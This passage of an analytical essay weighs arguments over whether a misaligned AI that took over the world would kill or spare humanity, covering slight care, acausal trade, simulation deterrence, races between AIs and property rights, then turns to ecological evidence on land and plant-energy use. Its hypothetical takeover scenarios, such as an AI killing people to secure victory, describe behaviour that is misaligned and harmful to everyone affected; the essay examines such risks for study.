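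An AI that cares very slightly about humans might boil the oceans and still keep billions of people alive in shelters. Greenblatt would count them as survivors. He would also count people who had agreed to be uploaded, or who would be content with it on reflection. But if someone is changed into an extremely different person without their informed consent, he counts that as death.

### Whether accidental care would aim at the right thing

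Christiano bases his case for expecting some care from AIs on humans, the only kind of intelligent mind available for study. People are not very kind to weaker creatures, but he thinks they would collectively give up far more than a millionth of their resources to protect the interests of existing weak creatures. To be confident that an AI would not give up even a trillionth, one must expect it to be a million times less kind than people are. No one was trying to make humans kind to other species as they evolved, whereas developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for seeming kind. He concedes that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if its training included enough cases where kindness was a serious handicap.

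*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar argument with an imaginary civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would probably not let it die out if saving it took very few resources and carried no risk. Training on human writing might give an AI a similar attitude towards humanity.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that making an AI care slightly about humans is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. He means care that would survive once the AI was extremely capable and had thought its values through. Yudkowsky explained the difficulty with an analogy in a question session with the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript*. A computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time still needs all of Windows 11, so someone has to do just as much programming.

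The comparison works if engineers have to build in the care deliberately. It is a weaker reply to Christiano, who expects care to arise by accident, as it did in people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer him better in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's online supplement, where they develop Soares's point that such care would probably aim at slightly the wrong thing. An AI that cared about people getting what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold human society to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them.

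Several of these futures are dreadful, but people are alive in them, so the argument is stronger against a good future than against survival. Christiano adds that someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help normally tries something else, which doesn't require a perfect understanding of what the creature wants. During their exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive but warp them. Greenblatt would count extreme enough warping as death.

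An AI that cares slightly about humans may not devote even a slight share of its resources to them. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI could likewise enjoy having people around and still prefer an extra galaxy, which holds about a hundred billion stars even if it is only a billionth of what the AI can reach.

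Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of care, one that leads an agent to keep giving up a small share of its resources however rich it becomes. He accepts that an AI that judged only the final arrangement of matter would not have it. But he says even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This seems to be the weakest point in the argument that sparing humans requires so few resources that an AI would do it. Sparing people stays easy if an AI's care grows with its wealth, but if it values them at a fixed number of stars, a larger prize makes them less safe because each month of delay loses it more stars.

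### Payment from far away

Even an AI with no concern for people might keep them alive if another party offered it something in return. In later comments, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake at about 35 per cent. He put the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at about 75 per cent, provided that they took part in such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, close to his original estimate of 85. But he agrees that they are correlated, since both depend on how common kindness is among powerful minds. That correlation lowers the combined figure, and the condition on the 75 per cent lowers it further. He also became slightly more pessimistic, and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to about 35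 per cent.

The simplest customer would be an alien civilisation that the AI meets while spreading through space. If there is any chance that such aliens would trade for living humans, it may be worth keeping some alive.

In another version, known as acausal trade, the parties can never communicate, so each predicts what the other would do and acts on the prediction. Suppose some humans elsewhere, perhaps in another branch of the quantum "many worlds", succeed in building an AI that shares their values. They could devote some of their resources to the goals of AIs they expect to have spared people in other branches. An AI that could predict this would have a reason to spare the people in its own branch.

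Simulations could have a similar effect on an AI that doesn't believe in deals of that kind. Christiano suggests that successful humans could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have conquered the world, and then reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had really won could not be sure that it was not in one of these simulations. If it gives probability p to being in one, expects a reward g for sparing people and would lose c by sparing them in reality, it should spare them when

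p × g > (1 − p) × c

A month's delay loses the AI one part in 60 billion of a universe. If the AI thinks there is one chance in a million that it is in a simulation, and the reward for sparing humans is a ten-thousandth of a universe, its expected gain from sparing them is about six times that loss. The probability and the reward are invented, but they show why people take the idea seriously when the AI gives up so little by sparing humans.

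Matolcsi (2024) defends the approach in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* and traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Bostrom later discussed it as "anthropic capture" in *Superintelligence*.

Soares doubts that anyone would trade resources for humanity's survival in particular. He asks why a distant civilisation with resources to spare would choose people over the countless other things it could use them for, such as giant gold obelisks. He finds it more plausible that aliens would buy stored scans of human brains, but the AI could kill everyone after making the scans. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider as bad as death. Deals with humans in other branches also depend on humans winning in a reasonable share of those branches, so they offer the least protection if building a safe AI is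 nearly impossible.

### When slight care would not be enough

Greenblatt lists several ways in which an AI with a small motive to keep people alive could kill them anyway, including impatience. An AI that values each year 1 per cent less than the year before would lose about one part in 1,200 of the value it stood to gain by waiting a month. That is some fifty million times what a perfectly patient AI would lose. Even at a discount rate of 0.001 per cent a year, the AI would lose nearly one part in a million, around the level at which Greenblatt thinks very slight care may not be enough. He points out that most impatient AIs would be less interested in taking over the world, because much of the value would be gone by the time they finished. They would also be more willing to accept a deal with people.

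Races between AIs worry Christiano most. Going a few days faster barely increases what the AIs will eventually get in total, but it may give one of them a much larger share. If two rivals each double their factories every month and one pauses for a month to build shelters, it ends up half the size of the other, a far greater loss than one part in 60 billion. Critch's competing firms face the same problem on a smaller scale. The danger is therefore greatest early, while the AIs are still fighting over the Earth. Once one AI has won, or several have agreed to stop racing, sparing people again requires giving up very little.

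How much this matters depends on how long such a race would last. Soares expects a single AI to pull ahead quickly, so he does not expect long fights over resources. If he is right, the strongest reason to think slight care would fail becomes weaker.

An AI might also never act on an aim that small. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out small, easily fulfilled wishes unrelated to the rest of their work, because even a trivial task takes attention and organisation. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that very capable AIs would fail in this way, since an AI running a huge industrial expansion might find it easier to attend to small things.

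Slight care for humans also does little to prevent deaths during the takeover. An AI that risks losing everything may kill people to improve its odds by one in a thousand, even if it would have used a billionth of its resources on them afterwards. Greenblatt was partly persuaded by the record of human coups, which usually kill a small share of the population. Commenters replied that coup leaders generally want people left to rule over, and an AI would not need them.

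### Would people let themselves be spared?

In 2026 another writer on AI risk, Levin, objected that Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in which billions die and billions survive. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. An AI that left only some of them alive would have to care enough to avoid wiping people out but too little to mind killing billions along the way.

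Levin also expects human defences to fail all at once. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and armies protect civilians until they lose. He compares this pattern to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board.

The point about defences is stronger than the comparison with airliners, because an AI that cared slightly would choose its actions partly to leave survivors, whereas nobody chooses the speed and angle of a crash that way. Such an AI might also be able to stop resistance without killing everyone. One reply to Soares in 2023 was that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every person using little more than the resources needed to keep that person alive. Levin's objection therefore applies best to an AI strong enough to win but not yet strong enough to guard the losers. It also challenges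 Greenblatt's average less than it seems to, since an average of 50 per cent does not mean that half of humanity dies in any particular outcome.

Levin puts the chance of extinction or the survival of a tiny remnant at 29 per cent, the chance that between 1 and 99 per cent of people die at 8 per cent, and the chance that fewer than 1 per cent die at 63 per cent. He says this comes to about 89 per cent expected deaths if there is a takeover. But the three figures alone give about 33 per cent (29 + 4), if about half of humanity dies in the middle case.

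Leaving out the 63 per cent gives the 89 per cent, because 33 divided by 37 is 0.89. Levin seems to count only the first two groups as takeovers, so every takeover in his calculation kills more than 1 per cent of humanity. Greenblatt allows for takeovers that kill almost nobody. If 20 of Levin's 63 points were such takeovers, the same calculation would give about 58 per cent, not far above Greenblatt's 50.

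## The case that a larger footprint need not mean more harm

Greenblatt and Soares disagree about how much an AI would care about people, but both expect one that doesn't care at all to kill people as it expands. Other writers doubt that expansion has to do so much damage. A powerful agent might want different things than people do, use less land for each thing it makes, or find it easier to buy what it needs than to seize it. Ants, for example, seem to have coped rather well with living alongside people, who are far more powerful.

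### Ants beside people

People have altered about 55 per cent of the world's ice-free land, but ants live in every land biome outside the polar regions. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) discusses an estimate of 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every person, based on samples of leaf litter covering about 26,800 square metres. Hardly anyone has tried to protect them. People poison ants in their kitchens and bury others under roads, but a colony needs so little that it can live in a verge or a crack in a wall.

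This is reassuring if a machine economy would leave gaps that people could live in. But people need breathable air, fresh water and living plants, so they have reasons to preserve conditions that also suit ants, while machines might need none of these. People also need far more room than ants do. The physicist Tom Murphy pointed out in 2026 that humans are megafauna, and that large animals with heavy demands do badly when many species are dying out. By his figures, the mass of wild land mammals fell from 80 kilograms per person in 1800 to 2.5 kilograms now. Much of that drop comes from human population growth, but the total mass implied by his figures still fell from roughly 80 million tonnes to 20 million.

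Even among ants, some species have fared better than others. In *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, Liu, Sarnat and colleagues (2025) sequenced museum specimens from Fiji, where nobody had monitored insects over the centuries. They used the genetic variation within each species to infer whether its population had grown or shrunk. Of the species found only in Fiji, 79 per cent are in decline. The decline began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago and sped up in the last 300 years, while ants that reached the islands recently are spreading.

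Fiji's endemic ant species that have held steady tend to be those that best tolerate farmland and towns, according to the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline*. Other endemic species have declined but not gone extinct. The researchers could not identify the exact cause, but competition from newly arrived ant species is probably part of it. A count of all the ants in Fiji could miss these declines entirely, because the new arrivals might offset them.

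Humans resemble the newcomers in some ways, since they are numerous, live almost everywhere and adapt quickly. Ants are therefore a better guide than the limestone snail to whether any humans would survive. The comparison would look much worse if common, widespread ants were also declining as people use land more heavily. Ants are generally more abundant in forests than in plantations, but Fayle and Klimes say that worldwide trends in insects and their relatives remain poorly understood, so the claim that ants are doing fine is partly a guess.

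In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that ants could do plenty of useful work for humans, and that the obstacle to trade is that nobody can talk to them. Grace is answering people who often object that AI won't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost perhaps $5 to provide in sugar, plus something extra to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, which Grace reckons is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner charges around $35 an hour.

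AIs can talk to people, so the communication barrier that prevents trade with ants would not apply. Readers of Grace's essay objected that people can communicate with dogs and horses to some extent, yet mostly own them instead of trading with them. A capable AI could also build a machine to do whatever people were offering. Grace accepts that AIs will probably do every human job better at some point, but adds that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If ants could understand an offer of honey in the garden in return for leaving the house, both sides would gain.

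People could find that kind of deal harder to accept. The ants can move to the garden, but eight billion people who agreed to make way for machines would need somewhere else to live. The machines would also need a reason to pay people to leave instead of driving them out.

### Growing rich within the law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks law could supply that reason. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares a future with far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property, and the locals' tastes and values hardly matter. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett similarly proposes legal freedoms for AIs, so that they can pursue their own goals openly within the law and have less reason to deceive people.

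Unlike the ant comparison, this argument applies even if the two sides want the same things. The machines could want exactly the land that people live on, as long as buying other land or renting this land was better for them than stealing it.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes when theft would seem, at first glance, to pay:

V − s > p

V is the value of the property to the thief, s is what the thief spends to steal it, and p is the value of anything the owner might have produced with it. Better machines would raise V and lower s, so on this test alone people become less safe as AI improves.

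The test leaves out how theft makes everyone else less confident of keeping their own property. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive gives the example of Alaska, whose wealth apart from federal property is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Each person in those states would gain about $3,000. But if Alaskans could lose everything, so could Texans, and people stop working and investing when they expect to lose what they have.

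Simple arithmetic shows how this could protect people. Suppose that people own a share h of all wealth, and that AIs own the rest. By seizing everything, the AIs gain h. If the seizure also raises by q the chance that each AI later loses its own property, the AIs lose q(1 − h) on average, so seizure pays only when

h > q(1 − h)

If people own half of everything, almost no added risk is large enough to deter the AIs from taking it, but if people own only a thousandth, an added risk of about one in a thousand is enough. By this reasoning, people would become safer as the AIs' share grew, because the AIs would gain less by taking the rest and would risk losing more of their own.

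All of this depends on q being more than a token amount. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human law gives other animals only the rights that human values grant them. People have taken over the homes of countless animals without making any landowner feel less secure. AIs could likewise uphold property rights among themselves while excluding humans.

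Animals never owned anything under human law, though, and people would begin with legal title to nearly everything. A more worrying precedent is the United States, which repeatedly took land it had promised by treaty to Native American nations while the settlers' own titles remained mostly secure. The settlers could see that they were not next, because the government was taking land from a group they did not belong to. This counts against the property argument, and AIs could tell themselves apart from humans at least as easily.

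The transition could be dangerous even if AIs would eventually find the law useful. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard bargaining model of war and finds that commitment problems are especially likely between AIs and humans. These problems arise when a side that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise to keep today's bargain once it no longer has to, which gives the other side a reason to attack early.

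Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law makes this worse. AIs cannot own property or make contracts, so they have no stake in the legal system. The result is probably a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by disempowering the other, no matter what the other does, even though peace would be better for both. They propose giving AIs the basic private-law rights that companies already have. That would give AIs something to lose, but it would also let them buy up land and energy faster.

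Secure property also does not support people who have none. Hanson's comparison to retirement works for people with savings, but many would enter this retirement without any.

### Machines with different needs

Machines do not need crops, and most of the resources they could use are far from where people live. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber said in a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* that AIs will realise that most resources are in space and not in the Earth's "thin film of biosphere". A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) went further and predicted that AIs would leave the Earth "and never look back". On this view, AIs and people would have no reason to fight over resources, because people can survive only in the thin layer of oxygen around one small planet.

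Bardi makes a more cautious version of the argument in *The Limits to AIs*. He accepts that people and AIs compete for land at present, but expects this to pass as AIs move to deserts, where there is more sun, and later into space. He bases the argument on a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into one flask with the same food supply, and one of them died out. In other experiments, Gause found that two species could live together if one fed mainly on bacteria in the open water and the other on yeast at the bottom. Bardi expects that something like the treeline on a mountain, which separates forest from grass, would eventually separate machines from people.

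Deserts have a lot of room for solar panels. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres. At 100 watts of sunlight per square metre, which is low for a desert, panels that covered all of it and converted a fifth of the light would deliver about 180 terawatts, roughly nine times people's current total energy use. Chips are also easier to cool in cold, thinly populated places.

As Soares points out, though, an agent can use both distant resources and nearby ones. People know the asteroids contain a lot of metal, and they still dig mines in Australia. AIs would find space travel easier than people do, but they would probably find mining easier too. A fast-growing economy might also fill the empty places quickly. If its energy use started at today's world level and doubled every year, then in a little over three years it would need more energy than the whole Sahara could deliver.

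Needing different resources is also not enough to prevent harm if both parties need the same place. The cement company in Malaysia had no use for the snails' food, but it wanted the hill they lived on. Different needs protect people only if the machines' sites, water use and pollution stay away from them, and only while better sites remain available elsewhere.

The argument would be weaker if AI companies chose to build on farmland or use scarce fresh water even when they could build in a desert. If land near cities stays more attractive because the power lines and customers are there, Bardi's treeline will be slow to form. Much also depends on whether computing in orbit ever becomes cheaper than computing on the ground.

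### Machines that need a cool planet

Other writers hope that machines will need the same things as people. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* mentions mutualism, in which each species provides something of value to the other, as one way for humans and AIs to avoid catastrophe. James Lovelock, the British scientist behind Gaia theory, thought people and other living things could provide something of value to machines. His theory treats the Earth's rocks, air, oceans and living things as one system that keeps the planet fit for life.

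In his 2019 book *Novacene*, Lovelock predicted that electronic beings would soon think thousands of times faster than people. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an article adapted from the book, Lovelock (2020) says there is no need to fear them because, "initially at least", they will need people and the rest of the living world to keep the Earth cool. But he thought they would probably see people much as people see plants, and might exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens exhibits plants.

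This argument works only if machines cannot cool the planet some other way, and Lovelock suggested one. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he said that machines might put up mirrors to reflect sunlight and that such projects would be well within their ability. They would have plenty of time to do it, because the long-term threat he had in mind was the slow brightening of the Sun, which will take several hundred million years to become unbearable.

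In a review for UnHerd, the science writer Tom Chivers objected more broadly that machines as powerful as Lovelock thought might strip away the warm atmosphere altogether or turn the whole Earth into processors. Even if the machines needed the living world, that would not mean they needed people. Forests and plankton do most of the cooling that Lovelock described, while people are currently warming the planet. Lovelock's argument also conflicts with the previous one, because machines that had moved to the asteroids would have no use for a cool Earth.

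### Getting more from less land

Ecomodernists, a group of environmentalists who set out their case in a 2015 manifesto, argue that people can protect nature by using land more intensively. A farm that doubles its yield can feed the same number of people from half the land, and the rest can return to forest. Dense cities and nuclear power also save land. The general idea is decoupling, in which output grows while resource use or harm grows more slowly or falls.

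The total depends on two quantities:

land used = output × land per unit of output

If output grows by 3 per cent a year and the land needed per unit falls by 2 per cent, total land use still grows by about 1 per cent a year, but if the land per unit falls by 4 per cent, total land use shrinks by about 1 per cent. An economy that doubles every year has to halve its land per unit every year to keep its total land use constant. So far, people's use of plant growth has still risen, though much more slowly than their economic output.

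Murphy replies that solar panels and wind farms address only a small part of the problem. In his view, they mainly preserve a way of life that destroys habitats and uses up materials on an enormous scale. A bulldozer clearing a forest does the same damage whether it runs on diesel or solar electricity. He adds that species losses were accelerating before fossil fuels became important.

That is a good argument against relying on clean energy alone. It is weaker against the ecomodernists' claim about land, since early farmers had low yields and so had to clear a lot of land for each person they fed. Better evidence against the ecomodernists would be total land use continuing to rise as yields improve. This can happen because higher yields make each hectare more profitable, which gives farmers a reason to clear more.

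Some of the possible savings in a machine economy have a hard limit. A solar panel that converts a fifth of the light it receives can improve at most fivefold, which would allow little more than two doublings of output. Getting more computation from each unit of energy could go much further, and nuclear plants already need little land.

Yet the land saved also has to stay out of use. Better farming can spare forests partly because people can eat only so much. An agent with an open-ended goal would have another use for any land it freed, so it would leave that land alone only if using it was not worth the effort or if somebody could enforce a rule against it.

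## How much of the living world's energy people take

Ecologists can measure whether people, as they grew richer, left more or less energy for other species. Almost every animal and fungus on land gets its energy from plants, either directly or by eating something that ate plants. Their food supply is net primary production (NPP), the plant matter that photosynthesis makes in a year, minus what the plants use for their own energy. If people take a larger share of it, other species have less to live on. Whether the harm grows in proportion to that share is less clear.

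Haberl, Erb and Krausmann (2014), in *Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production*, define the human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) as

HANPP = NPPpot − NPPeco

NPPpot is what would grow in a place if nobody used the land, and NPPeco is what remains there for other species after the harvest. People create the difference between them in two ways. They replace wild vegetation with something less productive, such as a car park, and they harvest what grows. The harvest includes roots, straw and any other plant matter killed in the process. Ecologists usually measure all of this in tonnes of carbon, which makes up about half of dry plant matter.

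Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, give world totals for cropland in 2020, and a 20-hectare field with average values shows how the formula works. Left to nature, the field would grow plants containing 110 tonnes of carbon a year. With fertiliser and irrigation, the crops on it grow 121 tonnes. The harvest takes or kills 86 tonnes of that and leaves 35, so

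HANPP = 110 − 35 = 75 tonnes

or 68 per cent of what would have grown. The field is more productive than the wild vegetation it replaced, but other species get less than a third of what they would have had.

Farms that take similar shares of potential plant growth can produce very different amounts of food. Farming takes 72 per cent of potential growth on African cropland and 63 per cent on Asian cropland, but Asian farmers harvest about three and a half times as much plant matter from only 50 per cent more land. This is the ecomodernists' best evidence, since raising African yields could feed many more people without leaving less for wild species.

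### Why estimates range from 3 to 39 per cent

Published estimates for the whole world differ more than tenfold, mainly because researchers count different things as taken.

| What counts as taken | Share of potential growth on land |
| --- | --- |
| Only the plants that people and livestock use directly | 3% |
| Also everything that grows on cropland and tree plantations, and whatever people clear or burn | 27% |
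| Also the growth lost because people converted or degraded the land | 39% |
| Potential growth minus what remains for other species | 24% |

The first three figures come from a 1986 paper by the ecologist Peter Vitousek and colleagues, and the last from a 2007 study led by Haberl. Under the second definition, all 121 tonnes that grow on the 20-hectare field would count as taken, including the 35 tonnes left for mice, beetles and soil fungi. In 2004 Marc Imhoff and colleagues estimated 20 per cent, with a range of 14 to 26, by calculating the plants needed to supply what people in each country consumed.

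Poor data explain little of this spread. Haberl and colleagues report that recalculating Vitousek's three figures with much richer data for the year 2000 gave roughly the same answers. The last definition is the most useful for asking what growth does to bystanders, because it measures what they have left. The 3 per cent figure is misleading for that purpose because it leaves out most of the side effects.

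### A century of growth

In *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013) used the last definition to track HANPP from 1910 to 2005. They used a computer model of the world's vegetation to estimate what would grow without people, and estimated harvests mostly from farming and forestry statistics. HANPP rose from 6.9 to 14.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or from 13 to 25 per cent of potential growth. With other assumptions about harvests, soil erosion and deforestation, the increase ranged from 99 to 129 per cent, so it is fairly safe to say that HANPP doubled.

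Meanwhile, the human population nearly quadrupled and economic output grew more than seventeenfold. Each time output doubled, therefore, the amount of plant growth people took rose by only about 20 per cent.

Higher crop yields accounted for most of the improvement in how efficiently people used land. Farmers expanded cropland from about 7 to 13 million square kilometres, but converting land to crops prevented slightly less plant growth in 2005 than in 1910. Fossil fuels also helped, because people burned less wood per head and tractors replaced farm horses, which freed the land that had grown their feed. In Austria before 1950, feeding draught animals took 15 to 20 per cent of all farmland.

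Some of this was a shift from one kind of footprint to another. Higher yields required more fertiliser, pesticides and irrigation, which harm wildlife in ways that HANPP does not measure.

A few countries have reduced their share. In Austria it fell from about 60 per cent of above-ground growth in 1830 to about 50 per cent in 1995, while the population doubled and the harvest grew by about 70 per cent. In the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe it fell from 22 to 16 per cent after communism and much of the region's farming collapsed. But a country can also keep its share down by importing food, as Britain does. In 2000, producing internationally traded crops, meat and timber took up to 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon, more than a tenth of global HANPP. The world as a whole cannot import food, and its share rose.

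HANPP has grown, though more slowly than the economy. Krausmann and colleagues estimated that it would reach only 27 to 29 per cent by 2050 if past trends continued, but could reach 44 per cent if people also tried to get much more of their energy from plants. That scenario adds 250 exajoules a year, or about 8 terawatts (trillion watts), which is well under half of the world's present energy use. HANPP's slower growth in the twentieth century therefore depended partly on people getting most of their new energy from sources other than living plants.

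The newest global series, from Matej and colleagues, puts HANPP at 11.7 billion tonnes in 2020, or 19 per cent. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 25 per cent because the methods differ. For example, *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* uses the lower of two estimates of how much cattle eat, while earlier studies used the higher one. Estimates of how much would grow without people also vary between vegetation models. Most are around 60 billion tonnes of carbon a year, but one is 78 billion. The real figure for HANPP is probably between a fifth and a quarter, and it is hard to say whether it has risen or fallen since 2005.

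### Is there a safe limit?

HANPP is one of the measures in the "planetary boundaries" framework, in which scientists set limits for nine processes that keep the Earth roughly as it was when civilisation developed. The limit for HANPP is 10 per cent, and high risk begins at 20 per cent. *Planetary Health Check* (2026), the latest yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), finds that people have crossed seven of the nine boundaries. HANPP belongs to the "biosphere integrity" boundary, which is in the high-risk zone and getting worse (Sangomla, *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, 2026).

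Globaia's *A Living Planet* (2026), a visual companion to the assessment, gives HANPP as 21 per cent. The Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) gave it as 30 per cent a year earlier. The drop must come mostly from a change in data or method, because people did not cut what they took by almost a third in one year. The choice of data and method matters because 21 per cent is just above the line for high risk, while Matej's 19 per cent is just below it.

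What happens at these limits is also unclear. According to Krausmann's figures, people had passed 10 per cent by 1910, and they have become far more numerous and richer since. This suggests that 10 per cent is a cautious guess rather than a point beyond which harm is sudden and severe. The limit could still be right, since the harm might be slow or might fall mainly on other species.

In *Breaching planetary boundaries* (2025), Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues looked for local limits. They divided the land into squares half a degree across, about 55 kilometres at the equator, and modelled each square for every year since 1600. They set the limits by comparing HANPP, and a second measure of ecological disruption, with independent signs of damage to ecosystems. For HANPP, PIK's *Biointegrity data viewer* puts the local safe limit at 5 per cent and the start of high risk at 23 per cent. People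 have pushed 60 per cent of the world's land past the safe limit and 38 per cent into high risk. Stenzel and colleagues say that finding a threshold for the whole planet needs more research.

These figures cover only land. About half of the world's primary production happens in the sea, according to PIK's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025), and people draw on that by catching fish.

### Does less energy mean fewer species?

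If wild species get less food, there could be fewer individuals, fewer species, or both. Ecologists have long noticed that places with more available energy tend to have more species, and this may be part of the reason why the tropics have so many. The ecologist David Wright wrote this species–energy relation as

S = kE^z

where S is the number of species, E is the energy available to them, and k and z are constants, with z less than 1. Suppose z is 0.25. Taking a quarter of the energy would then remove about 7 per cent of species, taking half would remove 16 per cent, and taking nine-tenths would remove 44 per cent. The number of individual animals could fall by the full quarter, half or nine-tenths. On this theory, the variety of life holds up better than the amount of it at first, and then drops steeply.

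Haberl and colleagues describe a long argument over whether the number of species rises with energy. Some ecologists thought that it peaks at middling levels of energy and then declines. A 1999 review found the two patterns about equally often, but a 2012 review concluded that earlier work had misclassified many of the studies, and that species numbers generally do rise with energy.

That evidence comes mostly from comparing places that are naturally rich and poor in energy, not from observing what happens when people take energy away. A few studies have compared species numbers with the plant growth that people leave behind and found more species where more growth remained. This support is indirect, because places where people leave little growth are often ploughed, sprayed and fenced as well, and it is hard to tell which of these did the damage. A direct test would require knowing how many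 species each place would have had without people, and nobody knows that in enough detail.

In some places, energy is also clearly the wrong thing to count. Irrigated desert crops can grow so well that more plant matter remains after harvest than the desert produced. HANPP is then negative, as if people had given wildlife more energy, even though many of the desert's species cannot live in a wheat field. So the species–energy relation seems a reasonable guide to large regions but a poor one to what happens when people replace one habitat with another.

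### Which mammals gained the energy

Mammals show more clearly who gained and who lost. Lior Greenspoon, Ron Milo and colleagues estimated in 2025 that wild mammals had a total mass of about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly the same as people and their domestic mammals combined. The mass of wild mammals has since fallen by more than half, while people and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. People account for about 400 million tonnes of that, based on eight billion people with an average weight of 50 kilograms, children included. Most of the rest is livestock.

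The total mass of mammals has nearly tripled, while the wild share has fallen from half to less than a tenth. People redirected a lot of the living world's energy, much of it to cattle, rather than simply removing it.

Wild mammals lost far more than the figures for plant growth suggest. Between 1910 and 2005, the growth left for other species fell from 87 to 75 per cent of its potential, a drop of about a seventh. Some of the mammal loss came from whalers deliberately killing whales, which made up much of the wild mammal mass in 1850 and do not eat land plants. But Murphy's figures, which cover only land mammals, still imply a fall of about three-quarters since 1800. Large land mammals declined partly because people hunted them and partly because they needed the same grasslands and fertile valleys that people wanted for farms. The 75 per cent also includes growth in places such as untouched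 Siberian forest, which does not help bison.

Large mammals were thus harmed much more than in proportion to the share of energy people took. This resembles the case where an agent wants the same land as its neighbours. Mammals may not be typical, though. Insects, fungi and microbes eat most of the plant matter that people leave, and most of them have no comparable records.

### What people take and what their bodies need

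People take far more plant growth than their bodies could use. Eight billion bodies run on about 0.8 terawatts. To compare this with HANPP, one has to turn carbon into energy. A gram of dry plant matter releases about 18.5 kilojoules when it burns, and about half of it is carbon, so each gram of carbon represents roughly 37 kilojoules. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds. Krausmann's figure of 14.8 billion tonnes a year then becomes

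(14.8 × 10¹⁵ g × 37,000 J/g) / (3.16 × 10⁷ s) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ W

which is 17 terawatts. Matej's lower figure of 11.7 billion tonnes gives about 14 terawatts. Fifteen terawatts is a fair round number, nearly twenty times what human bodies run on.

A breakdown by Haberl and colleagues for the year 2000 explains most of the difference. About 40 per cent of HANPP was plant growth lost because people had changed the land. Another 20 per cent was plant matter that people killed but did not use, such as roots, straw left on the field and burned vegetation. People used the remaining 40 per cent, well over half of it as animal feed. The plants people ate directly made up less than 6 per cent of the total, or about 1 terawatt.

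A competitor for land would therefore affect people long before it threatened the 0.8 terawatts that their bodies use. The world's cropland harvest in 2020 amounted to about 8 terawatts, counting straw and roots. A competitor that took a tenth of the cropland would remove about as much plant energy as all human bodies use. People could avoid starvation by eating some of the crops they now feed to animals, but food would become more expensive everywhere, and those who already spend most of their income on it would go hungry first.

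How far people can cut back depends on where they live. In 2005, HANPP was 5.8 tonnes of carbon per person in Latin America and 1.3 in Asia, according to Krausmann and colleagues. Latin Americans raise many cattle on pasture that used to be forest and export a lot of food, while Asians eat less meat, get high yields and rely on imports. The world could probably live on much less than 15 terawatts, but not on 0.8, since crops need roots and stems and some of every harvest spoils. Much of the land that feeds livestock is also too dry or steep to grow anything people can eat.

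A competitor that wanted electricity would need little land to match the energy people take. Without people, the land now under crops would store about 0.65 watts per square metre as plant matter, whereas solar panels would deliver about 20. Panels producing 15 terawatts would cover about 750,000 square kilometres, or 5 per cent of the world's cropland. If a machine economy of that size put all its panels on farmland, people could probably adjust, at least if the loss was spread widely. But if it kept expanding on farmland, it would need all the world's cropland after four to five more doublings.

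## How species losses rise as habitat is converted

If a machine economy spread across the world's cropland, it is hard to know in advance whether losing the last fields would harm people more than losing the first. But people have already taken a great deal of land from other species, and ecologists have spent a century working out how species losses grow as habitat is converted.

### How much land is left

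Crops cover about 12 per cent of the world's ice-free land, pasture 37 per cent, forests that people use 22 per cent, and cities, roads and other infrastructure about 1 per cent, according to the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2019). That leaves 28 per cent, nearly half of which is barren. The IPCC's pasture figure includes a lot of savannah and shrubland. *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025), from the UN's food agency, FAO, puts pasture at 32 million square kilometres, which is closer to a quarter of ice-free land.

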